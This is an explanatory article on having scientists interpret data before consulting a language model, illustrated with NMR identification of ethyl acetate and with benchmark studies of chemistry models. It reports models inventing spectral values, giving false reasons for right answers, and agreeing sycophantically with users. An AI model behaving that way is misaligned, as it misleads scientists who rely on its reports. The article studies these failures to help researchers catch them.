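# Human-first interpretation with language-model review: reducing hallucination in scientific data analysis

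## Interpreting data first and asking the model second: what the method is

Human-first interpretation with language-model review is a procedure for analysing experimental data with the help of a large language model, a program trained on text that produces text in answer to a prompt. The scientist reads the data, writes down a conclusion with the reasons for it, and only then consults the model. The scientist treats the model's answer as a *recommendation*, which may propose an alternative, a correction or a further check, and decides whether to change the conclusion. The scientist goes first because language models are known to give fluent, well-organised answers whether or not the data support them, and a reader who has not yet formed a view has little to check such an answer against.

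Identifying a molecule from its spectrum illustrates the procedure well because the answer is definite and the reasoning is short enough to follow in full.

### From signal to claim

An *interpretation* is a claim about what measurements show, such as which molecule produced a spectrum. Raw data usually need a good deal of processing before anyone can interpret them. In proton nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), for example, a routine way to work out the structure of organic molecules, the sample sits in a strong magnet and a radio pulse disturbs its hydrogen nuclei. The spectrometer records the fading signal they give off. This recording, called the free induction decay, is the raw data.

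*NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that goes from this recording to a proposed structure. Ordinary software first applies a Fourier transform, which turns a signal over time into a spectrum of frequencies. It then corrects the phase and baseline, fixes the scale against a known reference peak, and produces a list of the peaks that stand above the noise. The chemical task is to work out from this peak list which groups of atoms could give these peaks and which molecule contains those groups.

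In this system the language model starts from the peak list, and it may also edit the list, for instance by discarding peaks as noise. The carbon spectrum of the heart drug diltiazem showed 29 peaks, although the molecule has 22 carbons, and in its working the model attributed some of the extra peaks to solvent. Human chemists make the same kind of judgment. But attributing a peak to solvent is already a small interpretation, so the sequence separates processed values from claims less clearly than it appears to.

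A chemist can also bring the model in one stage earlier by pasting a picture of the spectrum into a chat window, though the model must then read positions off an axis as well. Or the chemist can bring it in one stage later and ask only for criticism of a finished conclusion. In every case, the scientist and the model need to start from the same peak list, or at least from a record of who changed it. Otherwise they may disagree about the molecule only because they are using different numbers.

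### Two esters with one formula

The following pair of compounds illustrates the method but is not evidence for it. Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate both have the formula C4H8O2. Each contains an ethyl group (CH3CH2) and a separate methyl group (CH3), with a carbon atom bonded to two oxygens between them. This middle piece is reversed from one compound to the other, so the ethyl group is attached to an oxygen atom in ethyl acetate (CH3COOCH2CH3) and to the carbonyl carbon, which has a double bond to oxygen, in methyl propanoate (CH3CH2COOCH3).

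*The 1H NMR spectrum of methyl propanoate*, a set of school-level notes by Brown, explains the NMR needed for the example. A signal's position, called its chemical shift, is its distance in parts per million (ppm) from the signal of a standard compound, tetramethylsilane, which chemists place at zero. Nearby oxygen moves a signal to higher values. The area under a signal is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it. If the adjacent carbon has *n* hydrogens, they split the signal into *n* + 1 lines. The CH2 of an ethyl group has three such neighbours and gives four lines (a quartet), the CH3 next to it has two and gives three lines (a triplet), and the lone methyl group has none and gives a single line (a singlet).

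An exercise on the teaching site nmr.tips gives a real spectrum of a C4H8O2 compound, with a quartet at 4.14 ppm, a singlet at 2.07 and a triplet at 1.27. Their areas are 5.10, 7.65 and 7.67 in arbitrary units. The total is 20.42 for eight hydrogens, or 2.55 each, so the signals represent two, three and three hydrogens. The lines in both the quartet and the triplet are 7.14 Hz apart, as expected if the two groups are neighbours. All of this fits both esters equally well.

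The position of the quartet settles the matter. Shoolery's rule, a piece of arithmetic that chemists use for quick estimates, adds a fixed contribution for each attached group to a base value of 0.23 ppm. For a CH2 between a methyl group and the oxygen of an ester, as in ethyl acetate, the sum is

0.23 + 0.47 + 3.13 = 3.83 ppm.

For a CH2 between a methyl group and the carbonyl, as in methyl propanoate, it is

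0.23 + 0.47 + 1.55 = 2.25 ppm.

The measured 4.14 is 0.31 from the first estimate and 1.89 from the second. Reference values agree. The shifts below for ethyl acetate come from a table of common solvents in CSBSJU's *Structure & Reactivity*, a university course text, and those for methyl propanoate come from Brown.

| Signal | Hydrogens | Ethyl acetate (ppm) | Methyl propanoate (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
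| Quartet | CH2 of the ethyl group | 4.12 | 2.32 |
| Singlet | lone CH3 | 2.05 | 3.67 |
| Triplet | CH3 of the ethyl group | 1.26 | 1.15 |

Reference values vary slightly. The singlet of ethyl acetate is at 1.97 ppm in a worked example from StFX, another university teaching page, and at about 1.9 ppm in the University of Bristol's *Spectra of ethyl acetate*. A difference of that size is harmless here because the quartets of the two esters are 1.8 ppm apart, but it would matter a great deal for two molecules whose signals differed by 0.1 ppm.

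The example also shows that a plausibility check can miss a wrong structure. The system built by Espejo Morales and colleagues tests each proposed molecule for the right formula, the right number of rings and multiple bonds, enough hydrogens to account for the areas, and the right number of distinct hydrogen and carbon environments. They stress that a structure that passes fits the data's constraints but is not necessarily correct. Either ester would pass all four tests on this spectrum, so if a model picked the wrong one, the error would show up only when the shifts were rechecked.

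### What counts as a hallucination

A *hallucination* is a claim that a model states as fact although the supplied data or established facts do not support it. Suppose a chemist gives a model the peak list above, and the model replies that the quartet at 2.3 ppm marks a CH2 group beside a carbonyl, so the compound is methyl propanoate. (This reply and the others below are invented examples.) The chemistry is sound, but the list has no signal at 2.3 ppm.

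A subtler reply would correctly name ethyl acetate but add that the infrared band at 1710 cm⁻¹ confirms the carbonyl. Ethyl acetate does have that band (the University of Bristol lists it), but the chemist supplied no infrared data, so part of the support for the right answer is a hallucinated measurement. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) accordingly separate three questions in *MolP2SBench*, a test of how models use molecular data: whether a model picks the right structure, whether its choice depends on the evidence, and whether its stated justification is consistent with that evidence.

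Other faults can look much the same on the page:

| Kind of output | Invented reply to the ethyl acetate peak list | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A quartet at 2.3 ppm, hence methyl propanoate | No such signal in the data |
| Misread value | A quartet at 4.41 ppm | A real signal with two digits swapped |
| Invalid inference | A quartet at 4.14, a triplet and a singlet, hence methyl propanoate | Correct values that do not lead to the conclusion |
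| Statement of uncertainty | An ester with an ethyl and a methyl group; cannot say which way round | An incomplete answer with nothing false in it |

Hallucinations, misread values, and invalid inferences overlap somewhat, since all three can lead to a claim that the data do not support. Distinguishing them is useful because each needs a different correction. The chemist can recheck the spectrum for a misread value and the argument for an invalid inference. A hallucinated claim has no source to recheck, so the chemist should remove it and everything that depended on it.

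Researchers use "hallucination" more loosely, and in several ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, a special case of error, and separates those that contradict the prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. The invented quartet contradicts the prompt. The paper attributes such guesses partly to grading. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on them encourages guessing. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also counts internal contradictions in a model's reasoning, which would include some of the invalid inferences.

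The distinction between hallucination and expressed uncertainty matters most for a reviewer, because readers are more likely to check an answer that expresses doubt than a confident error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the term "hallucination" for confident incorrectness, where "confident" means only that the response expresses no uncertainty. Of the papers on hallucination they audited from five major conferences, 35% used that definition. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. Published hallucination rates may therefore include answers that expressed doubt.

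Kim and colleagues also propose testing the model by rephrasing the same question and checking whether any version produces the right answer. If one does, the model could access the knowledge but failed to apply it. Otherwise, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. About ten paraphrases give a stable result. A chemist with an unknown sample cannot run the test as designed, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance, but answers that change with the wording are at least a warning.

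*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a test of whether a model will fabricate a value missing from a supplied document, which is similar to the laboratory case. The NMR equivalent would be to ask for the spacing of the quartet's lines when the peak list gives only positions.

### The steps

The method has five steps.

1. Record an interpretation, the reasons for it and a level of confidence, before seeing any interpretation of these data from a model.
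2. Consult the model, and keep both the prompt and the reply.
3. List the points on which the two readings differ, in values and reasons as well as in conclusions.
4. Check each difference against the data.
5. Record what changed, what did not, and why.

For the C4H8O2 spectrum, the chemist might first write that the molecule is ethyl acetate, because the quartet at 4.14 ppm puts the CH2 next to oxygen. The chemist would also record 95% confidence and note that a reference quartet far from 4.1 ppm would change this reading. If the model then returns methyl propanoate with a quartet at 2.3 ppm, the chemist lists two differences, the molecule and the position of the quartet. The peak list settles both because it has the quartet at 4.14 ppm, and the chemist notes that the first reading stands.

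The model's review can also lead the chemist to correct an error. A hurried chemist sees the familiar quartet, triplet and singlet, and writes down methyl propanoate. The model's reply includes the objection that 4.14 ppm is too high for a CH2 beside a carbonyl. This too is only a recommendation until somebody looks up the reference shifts. They support the objection, so the chemist changes the entry and notes the reason.

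The fourth step depends on *grounding*, which means tying a model's claim to something checkable outside the model's own text, such as a calculation, a database record or a measurement. Shoolery's rule is a calculation, and the table of solvent shifts is a record. Asking the model whether it is sure does not ground the claim, because the answer is only more of the model's text.

The third step can miss a *shared error*, a mistake that the chemist and the model both make on the same case, so that their agreement is misleading. If both answer methyl propanoate, the list of differences may be empty, and nothing prompts a check. A careful user will check the deciding evidence, here the position of the quartet, even when the two readings match.

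*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) lists hindsight bias among the biases that can affect work with language models. Once people have seen an answer, they may underestimate how unsure they were before. Writing a dated note with a confidence level gives some protection against that. The note also makes the fifth step possible, because it records the earlier interpretation that any change is measured against.

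### What changes if the model goes first

In *human-first* work, the scientist records an interpretation of the data before seeing any from the model. In *model-first* work, the scientist sees the model's interpretation before forming one, and then approves or corrects it. Phrases like "human oversight" and "expert sign-off" usually refer to model-first work. The two methods look similar when described, because in both the scientist and the model read the same data and the scientist makes the final decision.

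A scientist who interprets the data first has their own reading to compare with the model's. A chemist who starts with the model's answer, "methyl propanoate: quartet, triplet, singlet", will look for those three signals and find them. This influence of the first answer seen on later judgement is called *anchoring*. It can lead to *overreliance*, the acceptance of wrong advice. Going first lets the scientist form a view before seeing the model's answer. Whether that leads to better final decisions is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from medicine and decision research.

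Interpreting the data first also has a risk, because a scientist who has committed to ethyl acetate in writing may defend it. Passerini and colleagues describe confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support an existing belief, and algorithm aversion, in which users disregard relevant, correct information from a machine because it conflicts with what they already think. The result is *underreliance*, the rejection of correct advice. The method guards against this only by requiring the scientist to check each difference and write down a reason for dismissing it.

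### Blind and informed review

In human-first interpretation, the scientist interprets the data before seeing the model's interpretation. Whether the model sees the scientist's interpretation is a separate choice. In *blind review*, the model receives the formula, the solvent and the peak list, but not the scientist's interpretation, and proposes a structure. In *informed review*, the model also receives the scientist's interpretation and assesses it.

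In informed review, the model is given the chemist's reasoning and can identify a faulty step, such as assuming that the splitting pattern alone distinguishes the two esters, which blind review cannot do. But informed review is also vulnerable to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. A model that answers "ethyl acetate" in a blind reading gives a second answer to the question, but if the chemist has already proposed ethyl acetate, the model may be doing little more than repeating it.

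A file name that includes the compound can easily spoil a blind review by revealing the answer, and so can a request to "confirm" a structure. For this reason, Espejo Morales and colleagues stripped identifying metadata from the raw instrument files before giving them to their system. A scientist who wants both kinds of review should run the blind one first, since a model cannot give a blind reading in a conversation that already contains the answer.

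### Guidance in print

Early advice to chemists focused on the prompt. In *ChatGPT Chemistry Assistant for Text Mining and Prediction of MOF Synthesis*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to mine published papers for recipes for metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic linkers. They proposed three principles, beginning with "Minimizing Hallucination" and followed by detailed instructions and structured output. ChatGPT typically answered zirconium, incorrectly, when asked without further guidance which metal goes into a framework called MOF-519. When the prompt also told it to reply "I do not know" if uncertain, it did so. This helps with extracting facts from text, but it doesn't address whether the researcher or the model should interpret the data first, and it doesn't concern reading spectra.

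In *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, October 2026), Auslander tries to define where assistance becomes delegation. Under the sixth rule, on using chatbots to recall programming syntax, the model is speeding researchers up if they can independently verify that its output correctly carries out a decision they have already made. They have delegated if they cannot evaluate the output because they handed over the decision itself.

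Much of the list applies this idea to particular tasks. Auslander would not let generative models create or alter primary data and figures (rule 1), produce statistical results, or choose the statistical test, which the researcher should fix before the analysis (rule 2). Researchers should use models to help with code only if they could have devised the solution themselves (rule 3), and they should take responsibility for every line (rule 4), though models may freely suggest extra tests and possible bugs (rule 5). Rule 8 covers confidential data, and rule 9 leaves scientific judgement to people when AI agents carry out whole stretches of research.

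The two remaining rules are the closest to human-first review, but neither fully matches it. Rule 7 treats patterns that a model suggests in a dataset as directions for follow-up and never as evidence, so they have the status of recommendations. But it allows researchers to consult the model before forming their own view. Rule 10 has the right order, since it would bring in a model "after exhausting human review", but it applies to checking whether a manuscript's methods section matches the code or its figures match the tables. Auslander does not extend it to the interpretation of data. All ten rules are one expert's advice to computational biologists, and Auslander reports no trial of them as a protocol.

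A few other sources use or recommend the same human-first order. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) put a manual pass before a language-model pass when they extracted data from published papers, a task where the right answer is usually stated in the paper. A person then settled the disagreements. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), which is about how experts write criteria for grading AI output, recommends putting "the human action before the machine suggestion".

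Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, come closest to the method, advising researchers to form their own interpretation before asking AI for alternatives. They assume that AI is already more accurate than human researchers, but still want a scientific community whose members can explain findings, contest them and reject them when necessary, an ability they argue overreliance on AI would erode. If they are right, interpreting the data first would be worthwhile even with a model that never hallucinated. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test whether working in this order catches errors.

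## What language models get wrong when they read chemical data

Researchers who test language models on chemical data have found that the models invent values, misread signals, argue plausibly for wrong structures, and give false reasons for correct ones. A chemist who reads the spectrum before the model does will catch some of these kinds of error almost at once but miss others.

### Invented values

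In *Acquisition of absorption and fluorescence spectral data using chatbots*, Taniguchi and Lindsey (2024) asked six chatbots about dyes that do not exist. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4o, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and two versions of Google's Gemini in May 2024. The dyes had names that resembled real ones, such as "rhodamine 7G", which is one digit away from the popular dye rhodamine 6G. Each of the six questions asked for either the molar absorption coefficient, which measures how strongly a compound absorbs light at a given wavelength, or the fluorescence quantum yield, which is the share of absorbed photons that the compound re-emits. Taniguchi and Lindsey put each question to each chatbot once and sorted the 36 replies into four categories.

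| Category | What the chatbot did | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Gave numbers for the dye | 9 |
| Fooled | Misidentified the dye but gave no data | 2 |
| Feigned | Treated the dye as real but gave no data | 4 |
| Faithful | Replied that the dye or its data were unknown or unavailable | 21 |

ChatGPT 3.5 fabricated numbers for four of the six dyes, ChatGPT 4o for three and the free version of Gemini for two. The other three chatbots fabricated none. The count for ChatGPT 4o may be one too low, because in the paper's text it gives values for "coumarin 808", but in the table that reply is classed as "feigned". All three chatbots that gave numbers for rhodamine 7G treated it as another name for a real rhodamine.

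The label "faithful" is generous for some of the remaining answers. The name 10,10-diphenylanthracene describes a molecule that cannot exist, because it puts two phenyl groups on a carbon with room for only one. Three chatbots replied that data for it were not readily available, and none pointed out that the name makes no chemical sense.

These are old models, so a rate from 2024 is weak evidence about current ones. The examples are more useful because they show what invented data look like. ChatGPT 4o gave chlorophyll f, a real pigment, a nonexistent peak at 740 nm. It also moved a peak of chlorophyll d from 697 to 662 nm and gave it about a third of the accepted absorption coefficient. Taniguchi and Lindsey could easily catch these errors because they maintain a database of such spectra, but the numbers would have looked ordinary to a chemist without one.

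A false value can also come from a bad source. Copilot and Meta AI both gave a coefficient of 4,450 at 532 nm for tetraphenylporphyrin, a standard reference compound that has no peak there. Copilot took the figure from the homework site Bartleby, and Meta AI took it from Chegg, another homework site, which carried identical text. A chemist who asked both chatbots would have seen matching answers with different links.

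These tests all measured recall, since the chatbots had no spectrum to interpret. A model can make the same error during interpretation when it cites a literature value to support a structure, because the chemist cannot tell from their own spectrum whether that value is real.

### Misread signals

A model can also misinterpret a real number. For the dye 1,8-ANS, Copilot gave an absorption coefficient of 4.9 instead of the correct 4,950. A supplier's catalogue listed the figure in a unit a thousand times larger, which the paid version of Gemini converted and Copilot did not.

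In NMR, much of the difficulty is deciding which peaks belong to the molecule. Espejo Morales and colleagues found that their automated system struggled when a peak could be signal, solvent or noise. It then had trouble finding a molecule that fitted the formula, the peak areas and the number of distinct atoms together, and could get stuck in long reasoning loops. In one case, the carbon spectrum of 2,4,6-tribromoaniline had three evenly spaced peaks near 82 ppm that did not fit the molecule. The language model, Kimi K2.6, tried to explain them with several other structures, then baseline artefacts, then spinning sidebands, which are extra peaks that can appear when the sample is spun. A chemist might first suspect deuterated chloroform, a common solvent whose carbon gives three evenly spaced lines near 77 ppm, and check whether the scale was off by 5 ppm.

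Language models also make errors when they read plots and images. *MatQnA* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that accept images on ten techniques for characterising materials. Accuracy was lowest, at 80% to 85% depending on the model, for atomic force microscopy, which maps the height of a surface. Every model scored above 90% on infrared and Raman spectra. Among narrower tasks, the hardest were reading the temperature of a phase transition (82% on average) and judging the distribution of particle sizes (84%). Both require reading a quantity from the figure, whereas a model can often identify a familiar infrared band from its rough position.

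### Wrong structures with plausible arguments

The clearest cases come from MolP2SBench, the October 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues. Each of its 136 puzzles shows a molecule with a piece missing, two to four candidates for the whole molecule, and some data, such as an infrared spectrum or a list of carbon NMR values. The model picks a candidate and briefly justifies its choice. All the data come from calculations, and the NMR values cover only the atoms in the visible part of the molecule. The strongest models tested, all released between July and September 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

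In one puzzle, the candidates were an ether and an ester that differed only in the ester's carbonyl group. The carbon data came from the ester but left out the carbonyl carbon. Luna and Opus chose the ether, citing the lack of the carbonyl signal an ester should show. This would be a good argument with a full spectrum, but here the signal would be absent whichever answer was right. Sol also chose the ether, because it assigned the two lowest values to carbons bonded to oxygen. Only Astra chose the ester. It noted that the carbonyl carbon had been left out, and that in the ether one of the visible carbons would be bonded directly to an oxygen and have a much lower value.

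Xie and colleagues then replaced the data with the ether's and asked the models again. Astra changed its answer to the ether. Luna changed its answer to the ester, so it was wrong both times. Sol and Opus answered with the ether both times, so their second answer was correct even though the new data had not changed it.

Another puzzle gave the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. One candidate had a carbonyl where the other had a CH2 group. Carbonyls are polar, so adding one is usually expected to raise the dipole moment. But in this pair, the molecule with the carbonyl had a moment of 1.46 debye and the one without had 5.38. Given the lower value, all four models wrongly chose the molecule without the carbonyl.

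The benchmark contains 35 such pairs, and in ten of them the carbonyl goes with the lower moment. Astra got seven of those ten wrong, but only five of the other 25. The other three models each got seven or eight of the ten wrong, and seven or eight of the 25. They seem to have applied a sound rule of thumb without checking whether it held for the molecule in question.

A correct rule can also be too coarse to distinguish two compounds. When the choice was between a carbamate and a urea, Astra's answer relied on the rule that a urea's carbonyl carbon has the lower chemical shift. That is true, but the difference is only 0.18 ppm. All four models chose the urea, although the data came from the carbamate.

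A model working on an open-ended problem can settle on an idea too soon. Espejo Morales and colleagues report that their system sometimes committed early to one family of molecules and could not revise the choice, especially when the spectrum contained noise, impurities or overlapping peaks.

### Right answers with false reasons

In another MolP2SBench puzzle, all four models correctly chose an ester from its carbon data. Luna supported the choice by citing a "strong downfield 13C shielding peak at 167.54 ppm" as the ester's carbonyl. Ester carbonyls appear near 170 ppm on the usual scale of chemical shifts, so this looks like a routine assignment.

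The number was on a different scale. Electrons around a nucleus partly shield it from the magnet, and the benchmark lists this absolute shielding. A chemical shift compares the shielding with that of the reference compound, tetramethylsilane, which has a calculated value of 186.97 ppm. To a good approximation,

chemical shift = 186.97 − shielding.

For Luna's peak this gives 186.97 − 167.54 = 19.43 ppm, a typical shift for a methyl group. Shielding decreases as shift increases, so a real ester carbonyl would have had a shielding of roughly 17. The data didn't include the carbonyl carbon anyway, because it belonged to the missing piece. The other three models did have relevant evidence, since two visible carbons bonded to oxygen had fairly low shielding values.

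A reviewer who checks only the answer would mark all four models correct and miss the error. The chemist's notes may then record that carbon NMR confirmed the carbonyl, which could lead someone to skip an infrared measurement that would actually test for it. The chemist may also trust the model's reading of the next spectrum too much. Luna's failure on the ether and ester involved a closely related mistake, because it also reasoned about a carbonyl signal that the data could not contain.

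The shielding example is one of 24 cases that Xie and colleagues drew for close reading, so it does not show how common the error is. Their controls give some idea of how little a model's answers can depend on the data. They gave models the data of an unrelated molecule and measured how far accuracy fell. Luna's accuracy did not fall when the data was a list of proton peaks. It was right on 37.5% of puzzles with the correct peaks and 39.0% with no data, so the peaks did not improve its accuracy overall, although the task required a justification with every answer.

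Astra did far better on this control. Its score fell 36 percentage points when the proton peaks came from the wrong molecule. But it did not always follow the data. After it had answered correctly from a Raman spectrum, the researchers replaced that spectrum with another candidate's. Astra switched to the new candidate 65% of the time and kept its original answer 24% of the time.

### How well general models interpret data

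In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) tested models on ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 questions about organic molecules. The models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list, and they had no outside tools. The best performers were OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all "reasoning models", which generate intermediate steps before they answer. At their highest settings they answered 50% to 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 3% to 7% for non-reasoning models.

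In one task, models had to work out a molecule's structure from its formula and simulated proton and carbon NMR data. For molecules with up to ten heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), the reasoning models solved 73% to 94%. A harder version used drug-like molecules with up to 30 heavy atoms and added two-dimensional NMR, which shows how atoms connect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 10 of 50. The simulated data had none of the impurities that make real spectra hard to read.

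The reasoning models did best on trends in data, with 95% to 100%. Each question in this task lists seven molecules that share a core and carry different halogens at three positions, with a score for each molecule. The score is a simple sum,

score = *a* + *b* + *c*,

where each term is a hidden whole number that depends on which halogen occupies one of the positions. If replacing chlorine with bromine at the first position adds 4 in one molecule, it adds 4 in all of them. The model must predict the score of an eighth molecule, and the models often did so by writing out simultaneous equations. Adding noise to the scores left the results in the same range. Still, the task is mostly algebra, and Runcie and colleagues note that the numbers do not resemble real chemical trends.

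They also ran o3-mini five times on the whole benchmark. At its highest setting, it answered 33% of the questions correctly every time and never answered 29% correctly. For the remaining 38%, the result changed from run to run, so a chemist who asks one of these questions once may get a right or wrong answer by chance.

On MatQnA, scores look much higher. GPT-4.1 scored 89.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 89.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Doubao Vision Pro 89.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL 86.3%. These scores cover only the 2,219 multiple-choice questions. Weng and colleagues left out the 2,749 written-answer questions because scoring them is more subjective. GPT-4.1 was tested on questions it had written from more than 400 journal articles and a smaller set of expert cases, and specialists reviewed only a sample of them. The questions were also mostly easy for these models, whose average accuracy was at least 80% on 77%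 of them.

Of these tests, MolP2SBench covers the most recent models. Astra chose correctly in 93% of puzzles with infrared data, 80% with ultraviolet and visible absorption, 70% with proton NMR peaks and 66% with carbon NMR peaks. Chemists usually find NMR more informative about structure than ultraviolet absorption, but this benchmark withholds the most informative NMR signals, so the comparison somewhat understates NMR's usefulness. Astra reached 98.5% with every kind of data together, but Luna fell from 84% to 79% when the researchers added everything else to its infrared and Raman data.

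*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) reported that the models of the time made overconfident predictions and struggled with some basic tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall score on the paper's benchmark, ChemBench, but correctly predicted the number of signals in a molecule's NMR spectrum only 22% of the time.

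### Agents and specialised systems on real spectra

Espejo Morales and colleagues worked with experimental spectra and each compound's molecular formula. Their system gives a general language model NMR tools, tables of chemical shifts and the plausibility tests described earlier. They compared it with two general coding agents, which could write and run programs but had none of these tools, and with models that other groups had trained to turn spectra into structures. The table shows how often the first structure proposed was exactly right.

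| System | Spectra for teaching | 15 small molecules | 34 drug-like molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 with NMR tools | 81% | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 with NMR tools | 80% | 67% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 in the coding agent Codex | 62% | 40% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding agent Claude Code | 56% | 24% | 7% |
| Specialised model by Alberts and colleagues | 50–96% | 69% | 15% |

The specialised model also used infrared spectra, and its score on the teaching set depended on how much experimental data its developers had trained it on. It covered 171 of the molecules in that set, while the system with NMR tools covered 236. Two of the sets are small, so one molecule changes the score by 7 percentage points in the set of 15 and by 3 points in the set of 34. The scoring is also strict. A structure with the right connections but the wrong three-dimensional arrangement counts as a failure, even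 though ordinary NMR cannot always tell such arrangements apart.

None of this changes the main result, which is that the models did worse on drug-like molecules measured under realistic laboratory conditions than on clean teaching spectra. Allowing several guesses did not help much. The Kimi system's first five proposals included the right structure for only 29% of the drug-like molecules.

A system that only interprets spectra can do better on difficult samples. Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra*, trained one called MACROS on 100 million simulated and 1.6 million experimental pairs of spectra and molecules. One component drafts a structure, another predicts that structure's spectra and compares them with the measured ones, and a third revises the draft. MACROS identified 44% of 450 crude reaction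 products from recent papers without extra training on such samples, though the researchers gave it the starting materials as a hint. With further training on the relevant class of compound, it identified 54% of a set of natural products and 69% of a set of metabolites.

These results do not carry over to chat models, which make different kinds of errors. MACROS returns structures with confidence scores but no written explanation. It can return the wrong molecule, but it cannot produce a statement such as "the peak at 167.54 ppm is a carbonyl." A chemist who doubts its answer therefore has no written reasoning to check.

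### Why multiple-choice scores overstate reliability

Some of a multiple-choice score is luck. Suppose a model works out a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Random choice scores 37.75% on MolP2SBench. After correcting for guessing, Astra's 66% on carbon peaks corresponds to working out about 46% of the puzzles, and Luna's 48.5% to about 17%. In MatQnA, where the published examples have four options, the same correction lowers GPT-4.1's 90% only to 86%. But Runcie and colleagues point out that elimination often solves such questions without direct reasoning. If a model can always rule out two weak options, its chance of guessing correctly, *c*, rises to one half and the corrected figure drops to 80%. These corrected figures are rough, because real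 models do not always either know the answer or guess at random.

The wording of a question can also give the model part of the interpretation. In one of MatQnA's published examples, about an X-ray diffraction pattern of cobalt phosphide with added iron, the model is told that two peaks have shifted to higher angles and that no iron phosphide peaks have appeared. It only has to choose the explanation that fits. With an unknown sample, noticing the shift and the missing peaks is a large part of the job.

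The list of options in a benchmark also always includes the right answer, while a real sample may be a mixture or a compound nobody thought to list. The options may also be easier to tell apart than the candidates a chemist faces. Xie and colleagues removed groups of candidates whose data were too similar. Among the puzzles that remained, Astra's accuracy on carbon data was 91% in the third with the most distinct candidates and 35% in the third with the most similar ones. Chemists are more likely to want a second opinion on close calls, where an average score is least informative.

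### What a first human reading could expose

An invented peak should be the easiest error to catch, because a chemist who has just worked through the peak list will probably notice a signal that is not on it. For example, the peak that ChatGPT 4o added to chlorophyll f would stand out to someone who had measured the spectrum. An invented literature value is harder to catch because nothing in the chemist's own reading of the data contradicts it. If the model gave a false coefficient for a compound the chemist had never handled, the chemist would need a database to discover the error.

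If the model misreads a value that the chemist read correctly, their readings will disagree. Comparing the readings won't reveal a mistake made before either of them saw the data. For example, if the software set the scale 5 ppm too high, the chemist and the model will start from the same wrong list of values and may agree on what it means.

When a language model proposes a wrong structure, the chemist can compare it with their own answer. In the ether and ester puzzle, a chemist who had already written "ester" would have had a reason to examine Luna's argument about the missing carbonyl signal. A chemist who saw the argument first might well have found it convincing. The disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong, and the chemist still has to find out which.

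When a model gives the right structure for a false reason, the chemist and the model agree on the structure, so the chemist will find the error only by writing down reasons beforehand and comparing them with the model's. A chemist who had noted that the low values came from carbons bonded to oxygen would see that Luna had relied on a different peak, and could then ask what the number meant. Runcie and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully describe the computation behind its answer, so even a sound reason does not prove that the model used it.

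A chemist who interprets the data before consulting a language model cannot expose an error that both share. The rule that carbonyls raise the dipole moment comes from chemistry teaching as much as from any model. A chemist who relied on it would have picked the same wrong molecule as Luna, Sol, Astra and Opus, and would then have found that all four models agreed.

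## Does judging first protect the scientist from a wrong answer?

The case for human-first interpretation assumes that the first answer a person sees anchors their later judgement, that scientists who have already recorded a judgement resist this anchoring, and that their resistance keeps out more wrong advice than right advice. If all three hold, scientists who judge first will make better final decisions.

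The experimental evidence is good for the claim about anchoring, partial for the claim about resistance, and conflicting for the claim about selectivity. None of the experiments involved chemistry, and most used image classifiers or made-up advice instead of a language model.

Selectivity matters most, because a chemist who ignored every suggestion would resist anchoring perfectly and gain nothing from the model. How selective the resistance has to be depends on how good the model is. Suppose the model is right in a fraction *p* of cases. If judging first raises final accuracy by *g* points where the model is wrong and lowers it by *l* points where the model is right, then

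change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

If a model is right 90% of the time, judging first improves overall accuracy only if it gains more than nine points when the advice is wrong for every point it loses when the advice is right. If the model is right half the time, the gain only has to be larger than the loss.

### Anchoring in experts and lay people

The most detailed evidence on anchoring in professionals comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) showed 40 X-rays of dogs to 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars and asked which of 33 findings were present in each. An image classifier estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the estimates and flags with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional reading first, then saw the classifier's output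 and could revise their reading. Median experience was nine years in both groups. A finding counted as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the image earlier had reported it. The researchers favoured images on which those earlier readers had disagreed.

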